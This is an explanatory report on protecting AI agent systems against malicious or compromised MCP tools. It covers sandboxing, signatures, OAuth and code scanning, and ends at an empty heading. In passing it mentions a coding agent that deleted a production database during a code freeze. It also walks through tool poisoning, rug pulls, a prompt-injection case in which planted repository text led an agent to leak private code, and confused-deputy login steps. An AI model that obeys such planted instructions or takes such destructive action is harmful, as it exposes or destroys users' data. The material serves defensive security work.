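# Defence in depth against malicious or compromised tools in AI agent systems

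## What agent tools are and how they go wrong

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. A tool consists of a description, which the model reads, and code, which runs when the model calls the tool. Tools can search the web, edit files, query databases, send email and run other programs. Third parties write many of them. A tool can be malicious from the start, come under an attacker's control later, or contain a bug that an attacker can exploit.

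Defence in depth against such tools means placing several independent protections between a tool and whatever it could damage, so that if one fails, the others can still protect against harm. Authentication establishes who or what a party is, and authorisation determines what that party may do. Validation checks that a tool's code, description, inputs and results are what they should be. Monitoring means observing the tool while it runs. A sandbox restricts which files, network addresses, system functions and other resources a running program can reach.

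A chatbot produces text, which usually causes harm only if a person acts on it, whereas an agent acts without waiting for a person. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with partner agencies abroad, makes this distinction and adds that agents inherit the weaknesses of their underlying language model. The chief weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read. For example, a phishing email might cause an agent that sorts an inbox to download malware.

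### One tool call, step by step

The host application is the program that runs the agent, connects it to tools and enforces the user's choices. Examples are the desktop app Claude Desktop and the code editor Visual Studio Code. Suppose a user asks about the weather in New York. The host has already requested a list of tools from each of its tool providers. In the example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), one entry on the list has the name get_weather, a one-line description, and a schema, which formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. This tool has a single required input, a city name or zip code entered as text. The host places the entry in the model's context (the text the model works from) together with the user's question.

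The model matches the question to the tool's description and writes a structured request with the tool's name and the argument "New York". The host intercepts the request and forwards it to the program that provides the tool. The program runs and returns a short text, "72°F, partly cloudy". The host adds this text to the context, and the model either answers the user or calls another tool.

Longer tasks repeat the cycle. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes documentation for a codebase. It has one set of tools for reading and writing local files and another for fetching web pages. The model calls tools to read some source files, then to fetch a web page about an interface the code uses, then to write to a README file. The loop ends when the model gives its final answer, or when the agent program stops it because of a timeout or too many calls.

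The model never sees the tool's code during this loop. It chooses a tool based on its description, which is free text. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to such systems, that the protocol does not validate this text, and that the schema has its own description fields that can hold more. The host also combines all providers' tools into one list, so the model reads text written by one provider alongside the tools of every other. Tool results enter the same context as the user's instructions.

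### MCP and the permissions of a local server

The example follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Before then, developers connected agents to tools in ad hoc ways and duplicated much of the work. Products that have adopted MCP include ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editor Cursor, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. When the project released its current version in July 2026, it reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds probably account for many of those downloads, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people use MCP. But one directory alone, PulseMCP, listed more than 6,000 servers when Bühler and colleagues wrote.

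An MCP server is a program that provides one or more tools. The project's overview, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains that the program is called a server wherever it runs. A local server runs on the user's computer. The host launches it and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the plain text channels that every program has. A server that reads and writes the user's files is typically local. A remote server runs on its operator's machines, communicates over the web and usually serves many users at once.

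A local server normally has all of its user's permissions. Desktop operating systems attach most permissions to user accounts, and when the host starts a local server, the server runs under the host's account by default. It can then open the user's documents and the private keys for logging in to other machines, and it can contact any address on the internet. A weather tool, for example, needs access to only one address and no documents. Bühler and colleagues contrast this with Android, where an app declares the permissions it needs and the system enforces them while the app runs. MCP defines messages and roles but has no equivalent mechanism for declaring and enforcing permissions.

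The default made more sense in the setting MCP came from. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, MCP's designers had in mind a single AI application talking to a local process. The specification now warns of "arbitrary data access and code execution paths" (quoted in TechInformed) and leaves consent and tool safety to the people who build hosts, clients and servers. MCP's *Security Best Practices* goes further by requiring a host that offers one-click installation to show the user the exact command before running it, but it only recommends running the server in a sandbox with minimal privileges.

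A remote server cannot directly open files on the user's machine, but the user cannot inspect its code or sandbox it because it runs on somebody else's computer. The server receives whatever the model writes into the arguments of a tool call, and it often holds a token that lets it act in the user's account at another service.

### Malicious, compromised and faulty tools

A malicious tool is one whose author intends harm. It may still do its advertised job, such as returning a weather forecast, while also doing something harmful. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, notes that an agent cannot distinguish a malicious MCP server from a legitimate one. In its guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) describes a real demonstration in which a malicious server got an agent to expose a user's WhatsApp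 messages through a separate, legitimate tool.

A compromised tool was originally legitimate. An attacker may have altered its code (as with a modified Google Maps server that contacts a stranger's address), taken over the account that publishes its updates, or tampered with a software library it depends on. An attacker can also leave the code alone and deliver instructions through the tool, for example by planting them in a web page that it fetches.

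A faulty tool is one whose honest author made a mistake. The NSA describes open-source agents that ran tool inputs without sanitising them, so anyone who could influence an input could run their own commands. MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers during development, had a flaw with a similar result until version 0.14.1 fixed it. Many popular servers no longer have active maintainers, so their flaws are less likely to be fixed. Some faults cause damage without an attacker. The Model Context Protocol project's official guidance lists permanent data loss from bugs in legitimate servers among the risks of running servers locally.

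The distinction matters because different checks catch different problems. Research into an author's reputation may expose a malicious tool, but it won't catch a respected author's package that an attacker has recently hijacked. A code review for hostile intent may miss a bug introduced by accident. In each case, however, an attacker who gains control of the tool poses much the same threat to the host, because the tool runs with the user's permissions.

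A tool can also change after the user has approved it, and a harmful change of this kind is called a rug pull. MCP lets tool lists change by design. A server can announce that its list has changed, and the host then fetches the new one and updates what the model sees, but the protocol does not guarantee that the announcement arrives. The NSA warns that in many systems, a server the user already trusts can gain new capabilities or new access to data without fresh approval. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a weather forecast tool whose description is harmless at first. After the third call, the description changes to instruct the agent to read the system configuration file and retrieve API keys, the passwords that programs use with one another.

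### Three routes to harm

A malicious or compromised tool can do damage through its own process, the text it gives the model, or the credentials it holds. A protection that blocks one of these routes may leave the others open.

On the process route, the tool's running code does the harm by reading files, sending them over the network, deleting data or starting other programs. The model plays no part, and the damage can happen before the first tool call. One example in the official guidance from the Model Context Protocol project is a startup command that runs a malicious package and then uploads the user's private login key to an outside address. The upload would happen before the host could request a list of tools, so a system that inspects only tool calls would miss it.

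Local servers can use this route most directly, but a flaw in software on the user's side can open it to remote servers too. Shen and colleagues cite a vulnerability in mcp-remote, a client package for connecting to remote servers. A hostile server could run any command on the user's machine by supplying a crafted web address during sign-in. The flaw affected hundreds of thousands of developer environments.

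On the text route, a tool's text steers the model into misusing other tools, while the tool's own process may do nothing suspicious. Tool poisoning means hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description or other metadata. A poisoned weather tool's description might include an extra line telling the model to read a certain file and send the contents along with the location. The model would then open the file with a legitimate file tool, which is allowed to read it, and pass the contents to the weather tool. In a variant that Bühler and colleagues list as the puppet attack, the description of one server's tool changes how the agent uses a second server, for example by replacing the address that a web-fetching tool is about to visit.

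Malicious instructions work as well in a tool's results or error messages as in its description. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, hosts should pass error messages to the model so that it can correct its request and try again. These attacks work because a language model has no reliable way to tell retrieved data from commands, and MCP does not enforce a boundary between them.

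Shen and colleagues describe a case from GitHub, where programmers store and share code in repositories. Attackers placed malicious files in public repositories. When a developer's agent read one of these files through an ordinary repository tool, text in the file led it to call a second tool, which sent out data from the developer's private repositories. Both tools worked normally. Conventional sandboxing did not help, they argue, because the agent had privileged access and carried out the attack itself.

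The credential route uses access that the user granted on purpose. An email tool has to be able to send email, so a hostile one can send email the user didn't intend. According to the NSA, users of the GitHub MCP server give its tools blanket access to act on their behalf, which can extend to reading and writing in every repository, public or private. With that grant alone, a malicious or compromised tool can copy private material into a public repository. The requests look valid to GitHub because they carry the user's own authority. The same blanket grant determined how far the attack started by the planted files could go.

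Security engineers call this reach the blast radius, meaning everything an attacker could damage or steal by controlling a component. An unconfined local server's blast radius includes nearly everything in the user's account, while a token's depends on its scopes, the list of things it permits. The Model Context Protocol guidance describes a token that covers all files, all databases and all administrative functions because the host requested every available scope at the outset. Anyone who steals that token can access systems unrelated to the tool that leaked it. Cancelling the token also stops every workflow that relies on it.

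### Defence in depth, least privilege and the second boundary

The usual response draws on ideas much older than AI agents. Defence in depth takes its name from military strategy. The NSA developed it into an approach to information security in which several independent methods protect the same asset, so an attacker who gets past one still faces another. Least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs, comes from the shared computers of the 1970s, which held many people's programs and data. Jerome Saltzer formulated it in a 1974 paper on one of those systems, Multics. Seamons (2017) reproduces his wording in lecture slides, which say that programs and privileged users should operate with "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job". *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes the rule among eight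 design principles. Restricting a program's permissions limits the damage it can do, whether through an accident or an attack.

Government guidance on agents applies both ideas. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) asks organisations to combine strict privilege controls, continuous monitoring, strong identity management and human oversight. The NSA advises treating any tool execution through MCP as potentially high-risk, isolating each tool with the operating system's own security features, and denying access to files and internal networks that a server does not need. The NSA's guidance is based on case reports and engineering judgement, and does not measure how often each layer succeeds.

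Unlike the other layers, a sandbox does not depend on a judgement about the tool. Authentication, validation and user approval each end in such a judgement, and monitoring looks for signs that it was wrong. For example, malicious code may be well hidden, the tool's description may change later, or the user may click "allow" out of habit. The sandbox is a second boundary that still limits the tool after the checks on it have failed.

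Suppose the weather tool runs in a sandbox that allows connections to only one weather service and blocks access to personal files. If a reviewer missed a line of code that steals the user's login key, that line still runs, but the operating system refuses to let it open the key file. Manipulating the model through a tool's description or result cannot by itself get around this refusal, which is why Bühler and colleagues want the operating system to enforce permissions. Guardrails inside the model don't offer the same assurance, because attackers can persuade even well-trained models to ignore them.

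A sandbox restricts only what a tool's process can do on the user's machine. It doesn't stop a poisoned description, which leaves the sandbox as ordinary text through the channel the tool needs to work. Nor does it restrict what a tool does with a token for a remote service, because those actions happen on the service's computers. Authorisation has to limit access there. For example, a token that gives access to only one repository limits the damage even if everyone misjudged the tool that holds it.

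Chu makes a broader claim, stated as a theorem about a seven-layer model of agents, that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack localised at another. How widely this applies depends on what counts as "localised". The GitHub attack passed from planted text to over-broad credentials, and a control at either point had some chance of stopping it. A weaker reading is safer and still matters for design, because a stronger sandbox does not make up for a blanket token, and a narrow token does not protect the files on a laptop.

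The value of each layer also depends on the attacker. The threat model here assumes an attacker who controls one or more MCP servers, including their code, descriptions, results and the timing of any change, and who wants to steal data, corrupt it or disable the system. It assumes that the language model is not malicious and works on the user's request, but that text can mislead it. The host application and operating system are also assumed not to be malicious, although they may have bugs, as mcp-remote did.

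Other dangers fall outside this threat model. An agent can do great damage with sound tools and no attacker. In one case that Bühler and colleagues mention, empty inputs led a coding agent on the platform Replit to delete a live production database during a code freeze. A model with harmful aims of its own would be another kind of adversary, since it could deliberately misuse sound tools. Their own study is narrower still. It considers only attacks that reach files, the network or the operating system, and excludes those that only distort the model's reasoning or its answer. That restriction is sensible for work on access control, but the excluded attacks still matter to the person using the agent. For example, a currency tool that returns a false exchange rate can cost its user money without opening any files.

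## Checking which tool is running and what its credentials allow

Authentication between an agent and its tools has to work in both directions. Caller authentication establishes who is sending requests to an MCP server, so that a stranger cannot use the server to reach someone else's files or accounts. Tool authentication establishes that the server is the one the user approved. Passing one check is no evidence of passing the other. A user can log in to a malicious server with a valid token, which only tells the attacker whose data is arriving. A genuine server from a reputable company may still carry out commands from anyone who finds its address.

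MCP has detailed rules for identifying the callers of remote servers but, as Shen and colleagues point out, it does not require a server to prove its own identity cryptographically. A host trusts a server based on its web address or its path on the local disk.

### Names, versions, hashes and signatures

Users usually find a server by name. The public MCP registry lets anyone publish a server, and client programs install whatever the registry currently lists under the requested name. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) notes that the registry largely lacks the signing, proof of origin and automated malware review that older software registries built up over a decade. A matching name therefore proves only that the client found the entry it asked for.

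The names of individual tools are weaker evidence still, since each server's author chooses them freely. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, describe an attacker who copies a tool called "SecureDocs Scanner", including its description, its input schema and the claim that a company named TrustedSoft made it. The host then shows two identical entries, or merges them and possibly keeps the wrong one. The impostor sends every scanned document to the attacker and reports that it found no personal data. (Bhatt and colleagues call this impersonation "tool poisoning", though the term usually refers to hidden instructions.)

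Version pinning means telling the installer to fetch one exact release, such as 1.4.2, instead of the latest. It protects a user from later harmful updates, provided the registry never lets a publisher replace the contents of an existing release. It also delays security fixes until somebody updates the pin, and the libraries a package depends on can still change unless the user pins those too. A version number is a label that the publisher chooses. In another of Bhatt and colleagues' examples, the provider of a desktop wallpaper tool adds code that uploads financial documents but still calls the tool version 1.0, so nothing triggers the host to request approval again.

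A cryptographic hash closes that gap for anything the host can read. It is a short string computed from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. If a host records the hash of a server's package at approval and checks it before each launch, it runs the same package that the user or a reviewer looked at. The host can also hash each tool's definition (its name, description and input schema) and compare the result with the recorded hash whenever the server sends its tool list. This would catch the weather tool described earlier, whose description turned hostile after the third call.

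*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes Corvus, a scanner for MCP servers that makes a similar comparison. Corvus requests the tool list, waits 30 seconds or calls a tool, and requests the list again. It reports a rug pull if the names or schema hashes differ and the server sent no notice of a change. A tool whose definition stays the same for a week before changing would pass this test, so a host would have to repeat the comparison for as long as the tool is in use. A matching hash also doesn't show that a tool is safe, because the approved version may already have been malicious and the definition doesn't show what the code does.

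Digital signatures add information about origin. A publisher keeps a private key secret and uses it to sign a file, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. Bhatt and colleagues propose adding signatures to MCP through an extension called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI). Under ETDI, the publisher signs a definition that contains the tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions. The client then goes through these steps:

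1. It checks the signature against the publisher's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
2. It looks for an earlier approval. If there is none, or if the version is newer than the approved one, it asks the user.
3. If the version number is the same, it compares the definition's hash with the stored one. A difference suggests tampering, and the user has to approve the tool again.
4. It stores the approved version, hash and permissions for next time.

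If a server offers an older version than the approved one, ETDI lets the client allow it, warn the user or block it. Blocking seems the safer default, because an attacker could otherwise bring back an old release that has a valid signature and a known flaw.

A signature scheme must get the right public keys to clients, because signatures can't stop an impostor whose key the client accepts as TrustedSoft's. In the version of ETDI that uses OAuth, the login standard described below, a trusted identity provider instead vouches for each tool by issuing a token tied to the tool's identifier and version. The provider can withdraw the token if the tool turns out to be harmful. This moves trust to a few identity providers, so the compromise of one would affect many tools.

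Suppose the publisher of a popular email tool adds a line that copies every message to an outside address, then signs the new release. The signature is valid, the version number has gone up as it should, and the hash matches the file. These checks prove only who published the release. If an attacker stole the key, the checks prove only that someone with the key signed it. The user sees a request to approve the new version, but has little information to judge it by when the description and permissions look the same. The signature is still useful afterwards, because it shows investigators which key to revoke and which other releases to distrust.

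ETDI also handles changes in a tool's code less well than changes in its definition. Bhatt and colleagues suggest including a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal list of requests it accepts and answers it returns, so that changing the contract forces a new version. But the wallpaper tool in their example could start uploading documents without changing its contract. They published a modified MCP software kit to show that ETDI is feasible, but did not measure how many attacks it stops, how much delay it adds or how carefully users read the approval requests.

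### Why a remote tool cannot be pinned

With a local server, the host has the program file, so it can hash the file, compare the hash with the approved copy's and then run those exact bytes. The operator of a remote server can replace its program between two calls or run different code for different users. The host has only the server's address, a certificate showing that the server controls that address, the tool definitions and the answers to its requests. It can pin the address and the definitions, but it cannot pin the code unless the server has special hardware that attests to what the machine is running.

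A server's address may not last either. Padilla scanned the internet for MCP servers several times in July 2026 and could no longer reach 193 of 464 servers (41.6%) three days after confirming them. Many of these were probably experiments or temporary deployments. Others may return at a new address, and a host that had pinned the old one would then have to ask the user to approve the server again.

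### How often published servers change

Kraishan's census covered the whole public MCP registry in August 2026, with 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. For the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version, Kraishan compared the description, software packages and remote endpoint addresses in each version's registry record with those in the next.

At least one of the three changed in 51.1% of the multi-version servers. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, in that the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. In 4.2% (370 servers), a remote endpoint moved to a different host under the same registry name. If a client had already installed such a server, MCP would not notify it of the move.

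Drift of this kind does not prove malice. The census found rewritten descriptions on 36.4% of the multi-version servers, but it counts even a corrected typo as a silent change. Kraishan expects that most of the 370 moves were routine migrations, but a takeover would look the same to the registry and the client. The 4.2% figure probably understates how often remote servers move, because its denominator includes servers that run only locally. Only about 36% of the version records list a remote endpoint.

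The registry does not record tool definitions, so the census could not measure the changes that most affect a model. A publisher can add a hostile sentence to a tool's description, or change the code behind a remote endpoint, without leaving a trace in the registry. The results therefore show only how stable the listings are, and the tools themselves may change more often.

Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, and three quarters had changed within about a week. Many of these early changes may be authors tidying up a first release, which would matter less to someone who installs the server months later. Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious finding in Kraishan's code scan (odds ratio 2.96, 95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42), although the scanner raises many false alarms. Kraishan's preferred explanation is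 that careless development causes both.

Kraishan recommends that the registry record tool definitions, publish machine-readable differences between versions, and require new consent when an endpoint moves to another host. Client programs can already store the endpoint's host and the package's hash at first use and alert the user if either changes. In the census, about one in 24 multi-version servers moved to a new host during the registry's first eleven months, so users could reasonably be asked to review alerts for those moves. More than a third had a description rewritten, and many users would soon dismiss alerts that frequent without reading them.

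### What an OAuth token permits

Even the right tool should be able to do only what its user intends. For remote servers, MCP handles this with OAuth 2.1, the latest version of a standard that lets a program act for a user at an online service without having the user's password. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The client contacts the MCP server without a token. The server refuses the request and directs the client to its authorisation server, which logs users in and issues tokens. The client identifies itself there and gives a redirect address for the reply.

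The client then opens the user's browser, where the user logs in and sees what access the client has requested. If the user agrees, the authorisation server sends a short code to the redirect address. The client exchanges this code for an access token, which it attaches to every later request.

An attacker who intercepts the code could try to exchange it before the client does. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) prevents this. The client generates a random secret for each login and sends only a hash of it at the start. To exchange the code later, the client must send the secret itself, which the attacker doesn't have.

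A token's scopes might let a tool read a calendar but not send email. The token should also specify its audience, the server it is meant for. A server must reject any token with a different audience. Without this check, a malicious weather server might be able to use the token a user gave it to access the user's file storage.

MCP had none of these rules at first. Zhou and colleagues trace how they developed up to late 2025, and *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the latest revision.

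| Revision | Main changes to authorisation |
| --- | --- |
| November 2024 | No authentication requirement for remote servers |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE becomes the framework for remote servers |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server a token is for, and servers must check it |
| November 2025 | Clients preferably identify themselves through a document at their own web address; servers can ask for extra scopes as a task needs them |
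| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorisation server sent a reply, if the reply names one, and must not reuse one authorisation server's credentials with another |

In the June 2025 revision, the purpose of naming a token's target was to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The July 2026 check on replies counters a mix-up attack, in which an attacker runs one of several authorisation servers that a client uses and tricks the client into sending it a code from an honest server. Tabata stresses that these are established OAuth practices, which MCP has now spelled out for its own setting.

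But authorisation is still optional in MCP, and the OAuth rules do not apply to local servers. Model Context Protocol (2025) tells local servers to take credentials from their environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. The credential is often a long-lived API key. Any code in the server's process, including a hijacked library, can read the key unless the host keeps it outside the sandbox.

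### Short-lived and narrow tokens

A service usually cannot distinguish a thief's requests from the user's if both carry the same valid token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore recommends short-lived access tokens, which reduce the harm from a leak. Suppose a server accidentally logs a token that allows reading one code repository for one hour. A thief who finds the token can read only that repository, and only until the hour is up. If the token instead allowed reading and writing every repository for a year, the thief could copy or alter all of the user's code during that time.

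A short token lifetime does much less against a malicious tool that the user keeps using, because the tool receives a new token each time the old one expires. Only the scopes then limit what the tool can do, so a one-hour token with blanket access is still a poor choice for a tool from an unknown author.

Agents make it harder to keep access tokens short-lived and narrow in scope. A long task may outlast its access token, so clients use refresh tokens to obtain new ones without asking the user again. A stolen refresh token would defeat the purpose of short lifetimes. For client programs that cannot store a secret securely, such as desktop apps, MCP therefore requires authorisation servers to rotate refresh tokens, replacing each one when the client uses it. A task may also need permissions that nobody requested at the start. Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, a client asking for additional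 scopes should keep the ones it requested before. This stops the agent from losing access halfway through, but its permissions tend to grow during a long task.

Scopes also don't adapt to circumstances. For example, a token that can send email can send it to anyone at any time. Bhatt and colleagues propose a policy engine that decides whether to allow each call based on the tool's identity, the action, the resource and context such as the time or the user's stated purpose. The policy could also forbid certain sequences of tools, for example by stopping a tool with few permissions from calling one with many. The engine adds delay to each call, and somebody has to write and debug its rules. Every access also has to go through the engine, because it can't restrict a server that bypasses it.

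### Confused deputies and forwarded tokens

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. MCP servers are prone to this because many sit between an agent and another online service. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in detail and found that 81 connected to another service on the user's behalf.

Suppose a company runs an MCP server that gives agents access to a cloud storage service. The server has registered with the storage service once and uses that single identity for all its users. Alice has used it before, and the storage service remembers that she consented. The attack then goes as follows:

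1. An attacker registers a new client with the MCP server, which accepts registrations automatically, and gives a redirect address that the attacker controls.
2. The attacker sends Alice a link that starts a login for this client.
3. Alice clicks it, and her browser goes to the storage service. The service recognises the MCP server's identity, remembers Alice's earlier consent and skips the consent page.
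4. The storage service sends a code to the MCP server, which completes the login and sends a code of its own to the attacker's redirect address.
5. The attacker exchanges this code for a token and can now reach Alice's files through the MCP server.

Alice never agreed to give the attacker access, and the attacker never stole her password. PKCE does not help, because the attacker started the login and so has the secret. MCP requires a server in this position to ask the user for separate consent for each automatically registered client before passing the login to the other service. Alice would then see an unfamiliar client's name and could refuse.

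Zhou and colleagues found a related flaw in a real server for managing databases. During login, the server put the final redirect address inside a value that passed through the user's browser, without protecting that value against changes. An attacker could edit the address and send the altered link to a victim. After the victim logged in at the genuine identity provider, the MCP server would forward the resulting code to the attacker. Seven of the 119 servers had this kind of flaw. The remedy is to keep the address on the server and send only a random reference through the browser.

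Token passthrough, which MCP forbids, is a simpler mistake. A server forwards the client's token to another service instead of obtaining a separate one. This works only if the other service accepts a token meant for a different recipient, which removes the protection of the audience check. Kraishan adds that the service's logs then attribute the server's actions to the token's original holder, so an investigator may not see that the server was involved.

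Kraishan's scan found signs of token forwarding in 98 of the 14,353 servers whose code was available (0.68%), or an estimated 0.54% after correcting for false alarms. The practice is uncommon in published code, but the scan could not cover servers whose code is private. In one variant of ETDI's design, the host gives the user's token to the MCP server, which forwards it to the tool. This violates MCP's ban if the tool is a separate service, because MCP requires a separate token for it.

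### Servers that do not check their callers

An MCP server can also become a confused deputy without anyone manipulating a login, if it carries out every caller's requests once one user has authorised it. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion. It describes servers that log in to the workplace chat service Slack at startup with a powerful token and use that token for all later requests. Anyone who can reach such a server can read or post messages through it, and Slack receives only valid requests from the usual account.

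Huang and colleagues built a program called MCPAuthChecker to find the problem at scale, and ran it on the code of 6,137 servers written in Python or JavaScript. The program first locates where a tool request starts to run code, which is difficult because servers register their tools in many different ways. It then follows the paths from there to sensitive operations, such as running a command, reading a file or contacting a network address, and looks for an authorisation check on each path. If a check's effect is unclear from the code, MCPAuthChecker starts the server, calls the tool and tests whether the call succeeds. In a test on a sample of 100 projects, it detected just over 90% of authorisation checks, with a false positive rate between 4% and 5%.

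The program classed 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure. Some had no authorisation. Others checked authorisation once and reused the result for every later caller, or checked it for only some tools. The paper lists 2,554 servers as secure, which leaves 737 unaccounted for. If the program could not classify those 737, about 53% of the servers it did classify were insecure. Insecure servers were common even among projects with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub.

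These percentages measure missing checks in code, and many of the servers may not be open to attack, because the attack requires that someone other than the user can send requests to the server. A local server that communicates only with the host that launched it normally has one caller. The same code becomes dangerous when somebody puts the server on a network. One tool in the study passed its inputs straight to the version control program Git, whose settings can make it run other commands. On a network, that tool would let any caller take control of the machine.

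Studies of servers already on the internet therefore give a better idea of actual exposure. Zhou and colleagues searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. A manual check of 100 of these found one false match. Of the 7,973, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29.00% used a fixed key or token.

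Many of the open servers were probably harmless. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection and found mostly tests and demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database, left open by mistake. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

OAuth did not guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The most common flaw, found in 114 servers, let anyone register a client with any redirect address. An attacker could use this to send a victim a genuine-looking login link and receive the resulting authorization code. In 81 servers, clients could omit PKCE or use a weak form of it, and 72 servers did not show users where the code would go. Most of these attacks still require a victim to click a link and approve the login.

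The 119 servers are not a fair sample of all OAuth servers. Zhou and colleagues chose only servers that let clients register automatically, because their method depended on it, and automatic registration was also the source of the most common flaw. They also had to leave out many servers where company access controls blocked the tests, and those may well be better protected. The Model Context Protocol has since moved away from automatic registration, which a 2026 draft of its specification describes as deprecated and kept only for compatibility.

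Padilla's scans in July 2026 confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them, of which 91.8% did not use OAuth. This figure includes servers that use a fixed key, so the comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is not 40.55% but about 70%, which counts fixed keys as well as open servers. Padilla also left out servers that answered the initial greeting with an authentication error, which raises the share without OAuth. The one scan that counted servers whose tools needed no credential of any kind found 106 out of 464, or 23%.

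More worryingly, Padilla counted 687 tools across the 640 servers that were advertised as able to run system commands and required no authentication. Padilla identified them largely from their names and descriptions, such as "run_command", so some may be more restricted than they sound. If a tool does work as advertised, an attacker needs only the server's address to run commands on its machine, and every agent connected to that server is then using a compromised tool.

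## Checking a tool's code, description, inputs and results

Validation can happen at four points. Before installation, a scanner or a reviewer can examine the tool's source code or test the tool. Before the model reads the tool's description, the host can check it for planted instructions. During use, the host can check the arguments of each call, and check the result before it enters the model's context.

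### Scanning source code

The simplest scanners search source code for suspicious patterns without running it, which is known as static analysis. A scanner's precision is the share of its warnings that are right, and its recall is the share of real problems that it reports.

The scanner in the registry census used 31 patterns in eight classes. Kraishan checked 294 of its warnings by hand, 42 from each of the seven classes that produced any, and judged 165 correct, for a pooled precision of 0.56. Warnings about dependencies without a fixed version had a precision of 0.93, because the evidence is a single line in a file. Precision was 0.17 for command injection, in which outside text ends up in a command that the tool runs. Matching the line that runs a command doesn't show whether an attacker's text ever reaches it.

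The pooled precision figure gives each class equal weight. Weighting each class by its number of flagged servers gives about 0.68, because most of the flagged servers were open to the network without authentication, a class where precision was 0.71. One person did all the labelling, so the class figures are rough.

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SCAN-MCP, a scanner that combines static analysis with a language model. The scanner first finds each tool's code and the local functions it uses. The model then marks where outside input enters and where the code does something sensitive, such as writing a file. It proposes a path between the two and a test that should demonstrate the problem. Fixed rules discard proposals that the code doesn't support.

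SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports on 10,121 servers. Zha and colleagues sampled 100 servers and tried to reproduce all 150 reports about them in an isolated virtual machine. They applied the same test to four other scanners.

| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |
| The same language model alone | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 191 | 70 | 37% |
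| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| mcp-scanner (Cisco) | 2 | 0 | 0% |

SCAN-MCP's precision came with some loss of recall. AI-Infra-Guard found 43 confirmed flaws that SCAN-MCP missed. With its filters off, SCAN-MCP found 44 more, but these were among 369 extra reports. Nobody knows how many flaws the 100 servers contain, so the recall of all five scanners is unknown.

These results also provide little evidence about malicious tools, because the threat model assumes an honest server and an attacker who can only send it requests. SCAN-MCP therefore measures how many honest tools are open to misuse. Problems are harder to find when a tool's author wants to hide them. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, altered 31 real servers to imitate compromised packages and also staged other kinds of attack. Some of the threats they describe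 do not appear in the tool list, the user's prompt or the model's messages, so a scanner that reads only tool lists would miss them. Detectors generally did better when they also had a record of the tools' requests to the operating system.

Static analysers can also miss flaws in code written in languages they don't parse well. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested two analysers on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The static analyser flagged both Python servers but none of the seven in JavaScript, a language it could not parse properly. The other analyser, which ran the servers and observed them, flagged all nine. More than half of the servers in Zha and colleagues' collection contain TypeScript, a close relative of JavaScript.

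### Safe tools that are unsafe together

About 31% of SCAN-MCP's reports concerned combinations of tools on the same server. Suppose one tool runs commands but rejects any request that contains a forbidden command, such as the one for deleting files, and another only writes text to files. A reviewer could reasonably approve each tool on its own. But an attacker can use the second tool to save the forbidden command in a file and then ask the first tool to run that file. The request contains only a file name, so it passes the check.

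In general, one tool changes something that another tool relies on. The model or the user chooses the order of calls while the agent is running, so neither tool's code refers to the other, and an analyser that follows function calls finds no connection between them. SCAN-MCP instead takes each ordered pair of tools on a server and asks a language model whether the first could supply data to the second or create the conditions it needs. It then searches for chains of up to four tools that begin with outside input and end in a sensitive operation.

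In the sample, Zha and colleagues reproduced 19 of 20 reports about such chains. They also ran the last tool of each confirmed chain without the earlier steps, and none of the 19 harmful effects occurred. One chain involved a widely used server for controlling a web browser. Opening a page, clicking a button and uploading a file are ordinary actions, but together they sent a private file from the user's machine to an attacker's website. The maintainers first said the problem was out of scope, then fixed it about two weeks later.

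The 19 chains came from only nine servers, none of which had 50 or more tools. Servers that large account for almost a third of the chain reports in the full collection, and precision for them could be quite different. SCAN-MCP also ignores chains that cross between servers, although hosts commonly give the same model tools from several servers.

### Test runs

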